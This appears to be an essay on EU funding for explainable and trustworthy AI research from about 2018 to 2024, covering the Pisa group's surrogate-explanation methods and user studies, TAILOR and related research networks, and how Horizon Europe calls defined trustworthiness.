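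The last part of Giannotti's plan was to get from local explanations to global ones. GLocalX does this by merging the rules that explain many individual decisions into a smaller set for the whole model. A later method, ILLUME, instead learns one global surrogate and derives the explanations of individual decisions from it.

The project produced four families of methods, all of which learn from a black box's outputs. Giannotti's proposal also included a plan to borrow models from physics to capture how the data behind particular deep learning models arise, which would have been closer to a science of neural networks. The final report does not list this work among its main results.

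### Advice about heart attacks

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues did not test whether people could understand LORE's rules, leaving that to future experiments. The project later tested explanations on people. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) examined how explanations change the way health professionals use a computer's advice.

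The researchers recruited 31 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed the answers of 28: five doctors, 20 nurses and three others. Each participant read a patient's history and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the patient would soon have a heart attack, then made a second estimate after seeing the prediction of an AI system called Doctor AI. Everyone did this for two similar patients. For one of them, they also saw an explanation from Doctor XAI, which marked in blue the past diagnoses that had mattered most and in yellow the missing ones that would have changed the prediction. The order of the two cases varied at random.

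The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

I is the participant's initial estimate, F is the final estimate and A is the advice, which was always 100%. For example, a hypothetical nurse who moves from 40% to 70% has covered 30 of the 60 points between her initial estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0.

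Without an explanation, the median weight was 0, so at least half of the participants did not change their estimate. With an explanation, it was 0.31, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). However, participants did not report trusting the explained system more, and the explanation had no significant effect on their confidence in their estimates or their intention to use the system.

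Most of them did not like the explanations either. About half had complained that the prediction came without reasons, but when they got reasons, many found them crowded or vague. One doctor wrote that decision-making "became more of a lengthy and arduous process". Panigutti and colleagues thought that explanations of this type are better suited to engineers debugging a model than to doctors and nurses.

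So people followed the advice more when it was explained, although they were dissatisfied with the explanation. Whether this is good depends on whether the advice is right, and the study has a serious gap because Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom Doctor AI was right. The results would have looked the same if explanations had made participants equally willing to follow wrong advice. A persuasive explanation from an unreliable surrogate would be worse than no explanation. Panigutti and colleagues raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, and they planned to test wrong advice later.

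The sample was also small and consisted mostly of nurses. The project's final report lists more than 200 health professionals for this kind of testing, but the award-winning paper it cites analysed 28. In 2023 the team published a redesigned interface that drew on the participants' complaints and showed information in stages.

### Legal experts and a refused loan

The project's second test concerned the promise about the GDPR. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether the kinds of explanation that computer scientists produce would satisfy the law. Giannotti's grant and an EU training network on bias in AI each paid for part of the study.

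The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, and got nine usable questionnaires and six half-hour interviews. Participants imagined that they were legal consultants inside a bank that used a random forest to refuse loans to risky customers. The model was trained on German credit data and was right about 82% of the time. The bank gave each refused customer an explanation. Of the two refusals presented, one was correct and the other was of a customer who was actually a good risk.

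State and colleagues used four kinds of explanation. Two came from SHAP, a popular method that gives each fact a positive or negative share of the result. One of these covered the model in general, and the other covered a single customer. DiCE produced examples of similar customers who would have got the loan. LORE gave its usual pair of rules, one explaining the refusal and one describing the change that would have reversed it. Every participant saw the general SHAP chart and two of the other explanations, so only four people judged LORE.

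Those four disagreed about LORE's rules. One called them "hardly helpful", and another found them clearer than the alternatives. They agreed that the presentation was unclear, and that the rules did not show how changes other than the suggested one would affect the result. One thought a typical bank customer would find them too difficult. In the multiple-choice answers, participants judged that the rules did not adequately explain the reasons for a decision, and nobody was confident that a customer could use them to contest it.

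The other methods did no better overall. The experts found the general SHAP chart the least helpful because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. They valued DiCE's examples for showing which facts had counted, but one expert objected that a counterfactual the customer cannot act on is hardly an explanation. Another thought the examples would please customers, who would learn how to qualify next time, but would not help them detect discrimination. State and colleagues concluded that they could not say that any one method complies with the GDPR.

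The interviews help to explain why. A customer who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know whether it was lawful, and an explanation of how the model reached its result does not tell them that. A bank might accurately state that a customer's age lowered the score without telling the customer whether it was allowed to use age. Some participants asked for this kind of justification, and they wanted the same information whether or not the model had been right about the customer.

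State and colleagues recommended combining general and individual explanations, adding plain text to the charts, and letting customers ask for more detail step by step. These recommendations mostly concern presentation, and improving the algorithm would not fulfill them.

Interviews with nine experts cannot settle a question of law. Most of the experts were academics, and the authors found them through their own network. The study covered only the GDPR because the AI Act was still a draft when they designed it. They also told the experts to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, though they acknowledged that a real bank might mislead its customers. The assumption was reasonable for their purpose, but it meant that the experts judged only whether the explanations would be enough if they were true, so the study did not test the surrogate problem.

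The experts also doubted counterfactuals, but in February 2025, after the interviews, the Court of Justice accepted that a counterfactual might be enough to explain a credit score. Methods such as LORE and DiCE now seem more likely to meet the GDPR's requirement for an explanation than the experts thought, at least if the explanation is accurate and in plain language. Such an explanation still may not help a customer win a dispute.

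### Explanation as a debate

In its 2020 call, the ERC made a similar award to Francesca Toni, a professor of computing at Imperial College London. She received €2.5 million, according to Brogan's university news article *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible for health*. The project is called ADIX, short for "Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations". It was still funding some of her research in 2026, according to the acknowledgements in *Deep Arguing* (2026).

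In the CORDIS summary of her proposal, *A radical re-thinking of explainable AI*, Toni criticized most research in the field for producing "shallow, static explanations" that show little about how a system obtains its outputs. Researchers who want to reverse-engineer neural networks could make the same criticism, and she did propose to build simplified versions of the "inner workings" of AI methods. But she wanted people to be able to question an explanation step by step, and the system to revise its output in response. She also mentioned doubts about "regulatory and ethical compliance" and looked forward to a "human-centred but AI-supported society". The ERC gives no credit for such phrases, so she presumably either meant them or included them out of habit.

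She uses computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. A formula gives each argument a strength. Adding a supporting argument can never lower that strength, and adding an attacking argument can never raise it.

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) used this to explain how a neural network labels pictures. Its introductory example has two people, or software agents, deciding whether to eat at a pizzeria. One says that the place is highly recommended. The other objects that there is pineapple on the pizza. The first likes pineapple and counts the objection as another reason to go. The exchanges are "free" because the two sides can disagree about whether an argument is for or against a claim, which earlier systems of this type did not allow.

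For pictures, the arguments are visual features. One part of an image classifier turns a picture into internal features, and another turns those features into a label. Kori and colleagues compile a "codebook" of typical feature patterns for each label, and train a simpler classifier to reproduce the original classifier's labels from these patterns alone. They then train one agent per label and reward it for putting forward patterns that strengthen the case for its label.

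Suppose that the classifier labels a picture as a cat, with dog in second place. (The scores here are invented.) The cat agent starts out 80% in favour of "cat" and the dog agent only 30%, and 50% counts as agreement. The agents take turns:

1. The cat agent puts forward a pattern around the ears. The dog agent recalculates its score with this pattern included and gets 40%. The score has gone up, so it records the pattern as support for "cat".
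2. The dog agent puts forward a pattern around the muzzle. The cat agent's score falls from 80% to 70%, so it records an attack.
3. The cat agent adds a pattern near the whiskers, which takes the dog agent's score to 55%.
4. The dog agent makes one more attempt, and the cat agent's score drops to 65%.

Both agents are now above 50%, so the debate ends in agreement on "cat". The user can look at the parts of the picture for each pattern, in order, and see which changed the result. If the agents had run out of new patterns before they agreed, the debate would have ended unresolved, and the user would have learned that the picture is ambiguous to the classifier and why.

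Kori and colleagues tried this with two common types of image classifier, on photographs of animal and human faces. They report that the debates were more faithful to the classifiers than conventional explanation methods were. They also ran the method on classifiers they had trained with some wrong labels. The two sides' patterns overlapped more in these debates, as expected if the classifiers had not learned to separate the labels properly. This is encouraging, because a bad classifier should produce a worse-looking explanation.

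The method draws more directly on the model than LORE does, since it builds its arguments from the classifier's own internal features. But its final stage is again a surrogate, a simpler classifier, as Kori and colleagues acknowledge, and the original classifier does not reach its labels through debate. Their faithfulness scores measure how often the simpler classifier gives the right label, or the same label as the original. A high score makes it plausible that the whisker pattern mattered to the original classifier. Testing this would require removing that pattern inside the network and checking whether the label changed. The ERC has since funded researchers who make interventions of this kind in language models.

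## 2020 to 2024: TAILOR and the other research networks of Horizon 2020

The ERC pays individual researchers. The European Commission used a Horizon 2020 call for networks of "excellence centres" to get whole laboratories working together. Each network would be a group of universities, institutes and companies that followed a common research agenda, exchanged staff and trained doctoral students. The Commission planned to choose up to four networks and suggested a grant of up to €12 million for each.

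According to CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the Commission expected the networks to contribute to "ethical and trustworthy" AI, which it called the trademark of AI made in Europe. But explainable AI was only an example, listed in brackets with safety and reliability under one of four technical subjects. The other three were robots, perception and interaction with people, and hardware. A network could probably have won funding without studying explanation.

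In March 2020 the Commission chose TAILOR, AI4Media, ELISE and HumanE-AI-Net, plus a smaller project called VISION to coordinate them. Linköping University (2020) announced that their total budget was €50 million. TAILOR was the network devoted entirely to trustworthy AI.

### Fifty-four partners

Fredrik Heintz, an AI researcher at Linköping University in Sweden, led TAILOR. He also belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

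More than 130 organisations applied to join TAILOR. The network ended up with 54 partners in 20 countries, and around 100 other laboratories took part without being full partners, according to CORDIS. The University of Bologna, one of the partners, lists an EU contribution of €12 million for three years from September 2020. TAILOR finished a year later than planned, on 31 August 2024, according to *TAILOR*, the project page of VUB, a partner in Brussels.

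Split evenly, TAILOR's €12 million came to about €55,000 a year for each partner over four years, roughly the cost of one junior researcher. Giannotti's ERC grant, by comparison, gave €2.5 million to a single project. TAILOR's funding was enough to influence what people with existing jobs worked on together, but not to fund a large laboratory.

TAILOR spent its funding in four main ways. Its partners ran five basic research programmes, on trustworthy AI, combining different kinds of AI, how AI agents decide what to do, AI in social settings, and automating the design of AI systems. They wrote a roadmap of research problems. A "connectivity fund" paid for visits and workshops between TAILOR laboratories and others, and any AI researcher living in Europe could apply until the last deadline in April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*. The partners also shared training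 material, jointly supervised doctoral students, and founded the International AI Doctoral Academy with the other networks.

After 18 months the partners had produced more than 100 articles, over half of which they rated as top-level. But by their own count, only about 15 had authors from two or more partners. The pandemic had ruled out travel and in-person project meetings, which is a fair excuse. Still, the network was meant to produce joint work, and the partners might well have written many of the other articles without it.

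### Learning, reasoning and optimisation

TAILOR's founders wrote in the project summary on CORDIS that trustworthy AI still needed basic research, and that "the only way" to achieve it was to integrate learning, optimisation and reasoning. Learning means finding patterns in examples, optimisation means searching for the best choice within given limits, and reasoning means drawing conclusions from explicit facts and rules.

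A bank could use all three to decide which loans to make. A neural network learns from past loans how likely each applicant is to repay. Written rules exclude anyone under 18. An optimiser then picks the loans that should earn the most while keeping total lending below €10 million. If the bank refuses someone because of a rule or the lending limit, it can show them which one. But if it refuses them because the network gave them a poor chance of repaying, it still has the problem of explaining the network's prediction.

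TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, drafted about a year and a half into the project, attributes some of the distrust of AI to "the massive use of black-box methods relying only on data". It also says that the success of deep learning has created a false impression that AI is nothing but learning.

This position suited the people who held it, because researchers who had spent their careers on rules and logic had reasons to want them back in AI, whatever the EU required. The editors described Europe as the cradle of logic programming and constraint programming, two established methods for making computers reason from explicit rules. They admitted that Europe was underrepresented in deep reinforcement learning, apart from DeepMind in London. The Commission had already suggested much the same combination in its 2020 White Paper.

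### Replace the black box or wrap it

The roadmap covers 2022 to 2030. Its editors sent a questionnaire to the leaders of the research programmes but got too few answers, so they used workshops instead. They also drew on three meetings, on the public sector, transport and healthcare, which brought together 180 people from research, industry and politics.

The editors proposed two directions for explainable AI. One was to build models that are transparent by design and can take in existing knowledge. The other was post-hoc explanation, either of the whole model or of a single decision. They did not propose reverse-engineering black-box models, although they did want explanations to help people debug a system and find out "when, where and why" it had made a mistake, which reverse engineering could help with.

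The open problems on their list include:

- languages for explanations that both people and machines can use, such as logical rules or diagrams of causes;
- explanations that combine several media, for example text and images;
- standard measures of how comprehensible an explanation is, how closely it matches the model, and whether anyone can act on it;
- shared data and tests for comparing methods;
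- models that learn causes and not just correlations, which so far could not cope with thousands of variables or reliably detect hidden causes.

The editors also wanted explanations that adapt to their audience, from the people a decision affects to developers and auditors. For every aspect of trustworthiness, they thought industry needed methods to assess whether a system complies with the guidelines, repair it if it does not, and design new systems that do. This research agenda is close to one for legal compliance. Even for the risk that an autonomous agent might get out of control, they recommended human oversight and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification.

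The editors wanted to influence the Commission's future work programmes, but also promised to "actively pursue alignment" with them. Researchers advise the Commission on what to fund and then apply for the money, so it is hard to tell which side influenced the other. The editors planned a second and final version with firm priorities and dates. In December 2024, after the project had ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still presented the first version.

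TAILOR's other reference work is the *Handbook of Trustworthy AI*, an online encyclopedia for students, researchers and non-experts. Francesca Pratesi, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, explained in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* that the field lacked agreed terms and definitions, and that she and her colleagues wanted to create a common language. The handbook has one chapter for each of the seven requirements. In the one on transparency, TAILOR divides explainability into four problems:

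| Problem | What the researcher has to produce | Illustration for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | An account of the black box's whole logic | One decision tree that imitates the network for every applicant |
| Outcome explanation | The reasons for one decision | The missed payments that led to one refusal |
| Model inspection | A view of how the black box behaves as its input changes | A chart of approvals as income rises |
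| Transparent box design | A readable model that does the same job | A points table in place of the network |

The handbook defines model inspection in terms of changes to the input, though the name sounds like reverse engineering and someone could study activations under that heading. Its list of kinds of explanation (rules, counterfactuals, typical examples, maps of important pixels and so on) has no entry for working out what a network's parts do. TAILOR's *Dimensions of Explanations* defines an explanation as an "interface" between a human and an AI that must be both understandable and an accurate proxy for the AI. A proxy stands in for the model, so this definition treats a surrogate as a normal explanation rather than a poor substitute for one.

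The handbook's contributors wrote in their overview that TAILOR put more emphasis on post-hoc explanations than on transparency, but on the same page they promised to focus on moving from opaque models to transparent ones.

TAILOR's *Explainable AI* dates the subject's origin to the GDPR's entry into force. This is much better evidence of what funded researchers believed they were doing than of the subject's history, since the GDPR was only one of several likely influences. It supports the view that the law shaped their idea of an explanation.

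But the handbook's taxonomy comes from a survey that Giannotti's group in Pisa published in 2018, and the roadmap cites the same group's methods, including GLocalX, for post-hoc explanation. Pratesi had also published with Giannotti. The explainability part of a network of 54 partners therefore relied heavily on ideas that one group had worked out before TAILOR existed.

### The trouble with large language models

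Since 2022, the most capable AI systems have been large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, an approach that TAILOR's founders said could not be trustworthy on its own.

The roadmap's editors anticipated some of this. They added a section on foundation models, large networks trained for no particular task and then adapted to many, because these had become prominent since TAILOR's proposal. They described large language models, the type behind chatbots, as "extreme black-box models with a very limited explainability". They again proposed integration as the remedy, because they thought that language models could not manage "even very simple deductions" for lack of a connection to formal representations of knowledge. That judgement now looks wrong, since language models have learned through training to work through long chains of deduction without a separate logic component.

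A defender of TAILOR can reply that its thesis was about trust, not ability, and that solving harder problems does not make a neural network easier to understand. The thesis holds up quite well if it includes rules that engineers put around a large network, such as a program that checks its answers or blocks certain actions, because these give some assurance even if nobody understands the network.

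The reply works best where a program can check the answer, as it can with arithmetic or a delivery schedule. It works less well for a medical opinion. It also doesn't show that integration is the only way. If people are going to use large networks anyway, somebody needs to find out how they work, or at least when they are likely to go wrong. A readable replacement doesn't help if it can't do the same job.

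The cost of training is a poor explanation for why the roadmap does not discuss reverse engineering language models. The editors cited a reported cost of $12 million for a single training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which is about as much as TAILOR's entire grant. They pointed out that a single European university usually could not train such a model. That is a good reason for TAILOR's partners not to have built their own GPT-3, but reverse engineering requires only access to a trained model's weights, and the weights of smaller language models such as BERT were already public.

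### Correcting a bird classifier

TAILOR helped pay for work on redesigning the inside of neural networks. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) improved on the concept bottleneck model, a type of network that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020.

To identify a bird, a concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as the bird's size and beak colour, and then chooses the species using only those concepts. This makes the model partly interpretable by design and lets an expert correct a concept and see the answer change. For example, if the expert changes the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large, the model may change its answer from "crow" to "raven".

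The drawback is that the model cannot use information missing from its list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed this with an artificial task called Dot, in which a model must predict whether two arrows point in the same direction. The two concepts are whether each arrow points the same way as its own reference arrow. Even perfect knowledge of both concepts does not always determine the answer, so a model that can use only those concepts does badly.

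Other researchers had tried adding spare units with no assigned meaning. This makes the model more accurate, but it can then get its answer by a route that bypasses the concepts, and correcting them has little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead gave each concept more room:

1. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent".
2. From these it estimates p, the probability that the concept is present.
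3. It mixes the two lists: concept = p × present + (1 − p) × absent.
4. It joins the mixed lists for all the concepts and uses a simple weighted sum to choose the species.

Suppose the concept is "has white wings", the "present" list is (4, 1), the "absent" list is (0, 3), and the network wrongly puts p at 0.1. The mixture is (0.4, 2.8), which is close to "absent". A birdwatcher who can see the white wings sets p to 1. The mixture becomes (4, 1), and the network chooses the species again. To train the network to respond to such corrections, the researchers randomly replaced each concept's p with the right answer, with a probability of 25%.

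The researchers tested Concept Embedding Models on three artificial tasks and two sets of photographs: birds, with 200 species and 112 concepts, and celebrities' faces, with 256 classes and six concepts. On Dot, one of the artificial tasks, the models were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary concept bottleneck models. On the faces, they were about five points more accurate than a neural network with no concepts, although researchers often assume that a readable model has to be less accurate.

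In another test, the team trained models on a random quarter of the bird concepts and then used the resulting lists of numbers to predict the other three quarters. Concept Embedding Models reached 94.3%, against 91.8% for models with spare units. Corrections also raised accuracy much more for Concept Embedding Models.

But the extra room also lets a list hold much more than whether a concept is present. When the researchers deliberately made a few wrong corrections, accuracy fell less than in ordinary concept bottleneck models. They suggested that even the wrong list still carried useful information about the answer. They also found that, among birds with white wings, the lists for "has white wings" grouped birds of the same species together. The explanation shows the user "white wings: 100%" but omits the other information in the list, which the final step also uses. Some of the gain in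 accuracy probably comes from that information.

The model's first stage, which turns pixels into concepts, also remains a black box. Somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, which can take as much work as labelling the answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues said they were measuring "user trust", but they measured accuracy after simulated corrections.

The design still lets people change a value inside the network and see how the output changes, which LORE does not. Reverse engineers test ideas the same way, but here the designers built in the values to change, whereas a reverse engineer has to find them in a network that nobody built for the purpose.

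TAILOR deserves only part of the credit for the paper. It supported one of the twelve authors, AI4Media supported two, and HumanE-AI-Net gave partial support. The rest of the money came from another Horizon 2020 project, a Gates scholarship, and British, French and Belgian funders. The paper cites the GDPR as one reason unreadable networks are a problem, so the authors were considering the law, but with this many funders it is hard to attribute the choice of method to any one of them.

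### The sister networks and their successors

AI4Media brought together 30 partners, 12 of them from industry, to develop AI for the media in line with European values, according to Idiap, a Swiss research institute. HumanE-AI-Net worked on AI that improves human intelligence and organised much of its research as "microprojects", according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. ELISE received €12 million, the same as TAILOR, for fundamental research driven by machine learning, as Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe’s AI excellence* reported. Under one call, the Commission funded both TAILOR, which held that learning was insufficient, and ELISE, which was built around learning, so the call did not impose TAILOR's thesis. TAILOR and ELISE later led work on a joint research agenda, and VISION gave all four networks a common visual identity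 to signal "European excellence in trustworthy AI", according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*.

The Commission continued to fund research networks under Horizon Europe, where new networks had to show how they complemented the old ones. The European Commission's *New Projects in AI, Data and Robotics 2024 Edition* (2025) lists three of them: dAIEDGE, ENFIELD and ELIAS, which is about AI for sustainability. The call for further networks, on CORDIS, mentions new algorithms, ways of learning from less data, and "hybrid AI", a common name for the mixture of learning and reasoning that TAILOR had promoted.

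### Explanations for factories

The networks mostly did research, but XMANAI, a consortium project that began two months after TAILOR, was meant to apply explainable AI in factories. It received €5,998,902 and ran from November 2020 to April 2024, according to *XMANAI*, a project entry from the European Factories of the Future Research Association.

The project came from a call on AI for manufacturing, and the applicants' summary is full of the Commission's vocabulary, promising a "human-centric" approach "respectful of European values and principles". They planned to build "glass box" models whose results people in the factory could understand, including graph models, which represent things and the connections between them. They also planned a secure system for storing and sharing data and models, and applications for particular manufacturing problems, which they would demonstrate in four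 real factory cases.

This is user-facing explanation that involves very little law, because the decisions are about machine parts, not people with a right to contest them. XMANAI's applicants wanted explanations because manufacturers would not rely on predictions they could not understand, a commercial reason that would exist without any EU rules.

A factory is also a better place than a bank to test explanations, because a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail and gives rising vibration as the reason, the technician who replaces the bearing can see whether it was worn. A pilot could compare technicians who see the reasons with technicians who see only the prediction, and count how often each group replaces a sound part or misses a worn one. It would have to include cases in which the model is wrong,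 which the Pisa group's study of heart attack predictions did not.

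## 2021 to 2027: trustworthy AI as a condition in Horizon Europe calls

When Horizon Europe began in 2021, the European Commission wrote trustworthy AI into the topics it set for consortium projects. Applicants had to say how their work would make AI more trustworthy, but what that meant changed from year to year. The Commission stressed guarantees and transparency in 2021, cooperation between people and machines in 2022, and better data and lower energy use in 2023. In 2024 it wanted robust systems that could explain their conclusions, which generative AI was making much harder to achieve.

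### 2021: guarantees and understanding

The 2021 topic, which CORDIS lists as *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, covered five research areas, and each consortium had to choose one. The areas were new ways of learning, transparency, "greener" AI, AI on small devices close to their sensors, and AI in large communities of people and machines. Only the transparency area was mainly about explanation, so a consortium could win a grant without studying explanation.

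For that area, the Commission wanted approaches "increasing users' understanding of AI system behaviour", which it expected to increase their trust. Users can understand a system's behaviour without understanding its mechanism. For example, they may know that a bank's neural network refuses most applicants with two missed payments, even if nobody knows how the network arrives at those refusals.

The Commission also counted guaranteed performance as a form of transparency. If a developer can show, with a stated level of confidence, that a scanner finds at least 95% of the cracks in a certain type of pipe, an inspector knows how far to rely on the scanner even without an explanation of any single result. For many purposes, this guarantee is more useful than an explanation.

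Understanding an AI system leads to trust less reliably than the Commission assumed. In the Pisa group's heart attack study, health professionals followed advice more closely when it was explained, but did not report trusting the system more. People who understand a bad system should also trust it less. A consortium that measured its success by users' trust could score well by giving them a reassuring explanation of a faulty model.

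Every proposal had to show its progress in realistic uses, measure that progress, and share results on the platform that AI4EU had started. The technology had to reach readiness level 4 or 5 by the end of the project. The Commission encouraged consortia to propose technical standards "in support of the Commission regulatory framework" and to work with large and small European companies, but required neither.

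It also allowed proposals to address the "scientific foundations" for analysing AI systems. A reverse engineer could have cited that phrase, but she would have had trouble with the readiness level, which describes a technology rather than a scientific result. Finding the units in the bank's network that respond to certain addresses would be a scientific result. To reach level 4 or 5, she would have to turn it into something like a program that lets auditors find and test such units in any loan model, and then try the program in a laboratory or with a bank. Researchers in a young field can't easily promise that three or four years ahead.

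### 2022: people and machines as partners

The 2022 topic, *AI for human empowerment*, covered collaboration between people and AI systems, and each proposal had to choose one of two objectives. One was to study tasks in which a person and a machine share control in proportions that can change. For example, a drone might fly itself over open country but give its pilot more control near a power line. The other was to study systems that support decisions, and these projects had to assess the quality of the decisions people made with the systems.

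This assessment can catch a bad explanation that people like. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors are right about 70 patients in 100 on their own, 78 with a computer's prediction, and 74 with the prediction and an explanation. A survey might find that the doctors preferred the version with explanations, even though it made them less accurate than the prediction alone.

All proposals had to develop ways to improve transparency "in particular for human users". The Commission said this included explainability, guaranteed levels of performance and "perceived trust and fairness". Perceived fairness is a poor target by itself, since a system can seem fair without being fair, but the Commission asked for actual fairness and accuracy elsewhere in the text. Consortia also had to devote part of their effort to involving citizens in AI development and reach level 4 or 5, as in 2021.

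Of the four yearly topics, this one left the least room for reverse engineering. However, nobody would expect a call for research on interaction to fund reverse-engineering networks. The topic is evidence of what the Commission chose to fund that year, but only weak evidence that it diverted anyone from other work.

The European Commission's brochure of new projects lists five winners: AI4REALNET, HumAIne, PEER, TANGO and THEMIS 5.0. HumAIne is also one of six projects described in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). The European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages these grants for the Commission, published the account in June 2026 ahead of a workshop where the six projects were to compare methods.

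HumAIne combines active learning with neuro-symbolic AI. In active learning, a model refers cases to a person when its predictions are uncertain. If it puts the chance that a photographed leaf is diseased at 52%, it sends the picture to the farmer, whose answer becomes a new training example. It does not send a picture when the chance is 99%. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with rules that people can read. The consortium wants people and machines to share a vocabulary, because users cannot understand explanations in terms they do not know. Its documents on CORDIS include a first version of a set of explanation methods with a benchmark for testing them, and it plans trials in healthcare, farming and industry.

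### 2023: data, energy and pilots

*Efficient trustworthy AI*, the European Commission's slides for applicants, lists a budget of €35 million for the 2023 topic, with €7 million to €9 million for each project. Consortia had to choose between preparing better training data and building lighter models that need less data and energy. The Commission promised to fund the best proposal in each area if it passed the thresholds. Projects were again expected to reach readiness level 4 or 5 by the end.

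"Trustworthy" here meant mainly that the training data should be representative, unbiased and compliant with the law. Explanation was not among the aims. The Commission warned mainly against proposals that offered only small advances.

The Commission's warnings for a second topic were blunter. The topic offered €24 million for three large pilots, which had to reach level 6 or 7, meaning a prototype demonstrated in realistic or actual working conditions. A slide headed "We do NOT want" listed "academic focus with limited potential for commercial exploitation" and a lack of end users. The Commission equated involving end users with the human-centric approach, so here that framing clearly did push research towards users. But pilots come late in development, and reverse engineers would have had little reason to apply.

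FAITH, one of the three pilots, is developing a way to assess whether an AI system is trustworthy at every stage, from preparing the data to running the finished product. According to HaDEA, the consortium will test it in seven areas, including robotics, education, media and transport, and use a two-phase evaluation to apply lessons from one sector to another. This is closer to auditing than to explaining, and a good audit does not always need an explanation. For example, an auditor can submit matched applications to a recruitment program to find out whether it rejects more women than equally qualified men.

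A third 2023 topic funded prizes. The organisers had €4 million and had to prepare at least three public challenges. At least half of the money was for awards of up to €500,000 each. The possible subjects included explainability and robustness, and the organisers would work on these two with the projects funded in 2024. The grant went to the AI-BOOST project.

The outcome of a challenge on explanation would depend heavily on how entries are scored. If the judges ask users whether they understood, the scoring would favour clear writers and good designers. If they switch off part of a model and check whether the explanation predicted the new output, it would favour researchers who reverse-engineer models. Either choice was defensible because there were no agreed measures, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had pointed out in 2019.

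### EXTRA-BRAIN: "explainable" in the title

According to the European Commission's brochure, the four consortia that won the efficiency topic were AI-DAPT, EXTRA-BRAIN, MANOLO and RAIDO. EXTRA-BRAIN's full title begins "Explainable Trustworthy brain-like AI", although the Commission was funding work on efficiency rather than explainability.

*Brain-like neural networks for energy-efficient AI solutions*, the CORDIS summary of the EXTRA-BRAIN proposal, describes a plan to replace ordinary neural networks with ones that work more like a brain. Most networks learn by a global rule, in which the training program compares the output with the right answer, then works backwards through every layer to decide how each adjustable number should change. This takes a lot of computing. EXTRA-BRAIN's networks learn by local rules, under which a connection changes only according to the activity of the two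 units it joins.

The project builds on a type of network from KTH, a university in Stockholm, called the Bayesian Confidence Propagating Neural Network. In its standard form, the strength of a connection is:

weight = log [ P(both units active) / (P(first active) × P(second active)) ]

Suppose one unit is active for 20% of the training examples and another for 10%. If they were independent, both would be active for about 2% of the examples. If both are active for 8%, the weight is log(0.08 / 0.02), or about 1.4, and activity in one unit encourages activity in the other. If both are active for only 1%, the weight is about −0.7, and activity in one discourages activity in the other.

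Each connection therefore has a plain meaning, unlike the numbers in an ordinary network. This makes the network easier to read, but it doesn't make a decision readable, because a decision may involve thousands of these connections and the units need not stand for anything a person would recognise.

In CORDIS's *Explainable Trustworthy brain-like AI for Data Intensive Applications*, the consortium reports that in its first 18 months, to June 2025, it built and tested the networks, measured their performance and energy use on reconfigurable chips, and applied for a patent on a method that allocates users to computers in a telecoms network. It also made a prototype that helps a four-legged search-and-rescue robot see.

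The consortium had made less progress on explainability. It had collected users' requirements and reviewed what explanations each application needed, and CORDIS also lists a first-stage report on explainable brain-like methods. In digital finance, the application whose customers are most likely to want reasons, the team was using "more traditional deep learning". This was not a failure, since the Commission had asked for efficiency and the consortium had produced some, but it shows that counting projects by their titles can be misleading.

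### A topic written twice

The Commission had planned to fund research on explainable AI in 2024 through the first version of *Explainable and Robust AI*, a €30 million topic due to open on 15 November 2023. Four weeks before that date, it announced that it intended to cancel the topic, and it did so on the opening day. Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU digital funding, keeps the notices on its page *Explainable and Robust AI*. The Commission wanted new topics that would "better support the policy needs" arising from the rapid development of AI, and said that generative AI could be an important part of them.

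It published the replacement in April 2024. The two texts on CORDIS, the cancelled version and the final one, are nearly the same, which makes the changes easy to see:

| | Cancelled version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €30 million | €15 million |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Named in both possible outcomes |
| Existing explanation methods | No comment | Normally unable to explain generative AI's outputs |
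| Methods added to the suggestions | | Alternative architectures, self-supervised learning, fine-tuning of foundation models, neuro-symbolic methods |
| What an explanation must be | Meaningful to the user | Meaningful to the user |
| Readiness level | From 2–3 to 4–5 | From 2–3 to 4–5 |

The Commission halved the budget and admitted that the problem had become much harder, but it kept the same idea of an explanation. The phrase about the user predates the concern with chatbots. The Commission doesn't seem to have asked whether researchers can explain to users a model that they cannot explain to themselves, or at least the text doesn't answer that question.

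The admission was accurate, because LORE works on a bank's network where the input is a row of facts and the output is a yes or a no. A chatbot takes text of almost any length and may return a page of prose. Changing one word of the question may alter every sentence of the answer, so there is no single yes or no for LORE's decision tree to imitate, and it isn't obvious which other questions count as similar.

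### What the 2024 topic required

Consortia had to contribute to one of two outcomes, either better robustness, performance and reliability or better explainability, accountability, transparency and autonomy. So a project on robustness alone was enough, despite the title.

The other requirements applied to all consortia. They needed experts in the sectors where they would test their systems and, where appropriate, social scientists. They had to take part in the prize challenges, contribute to meeting the requirements of trustworthy AI, measure their progress and share their results.

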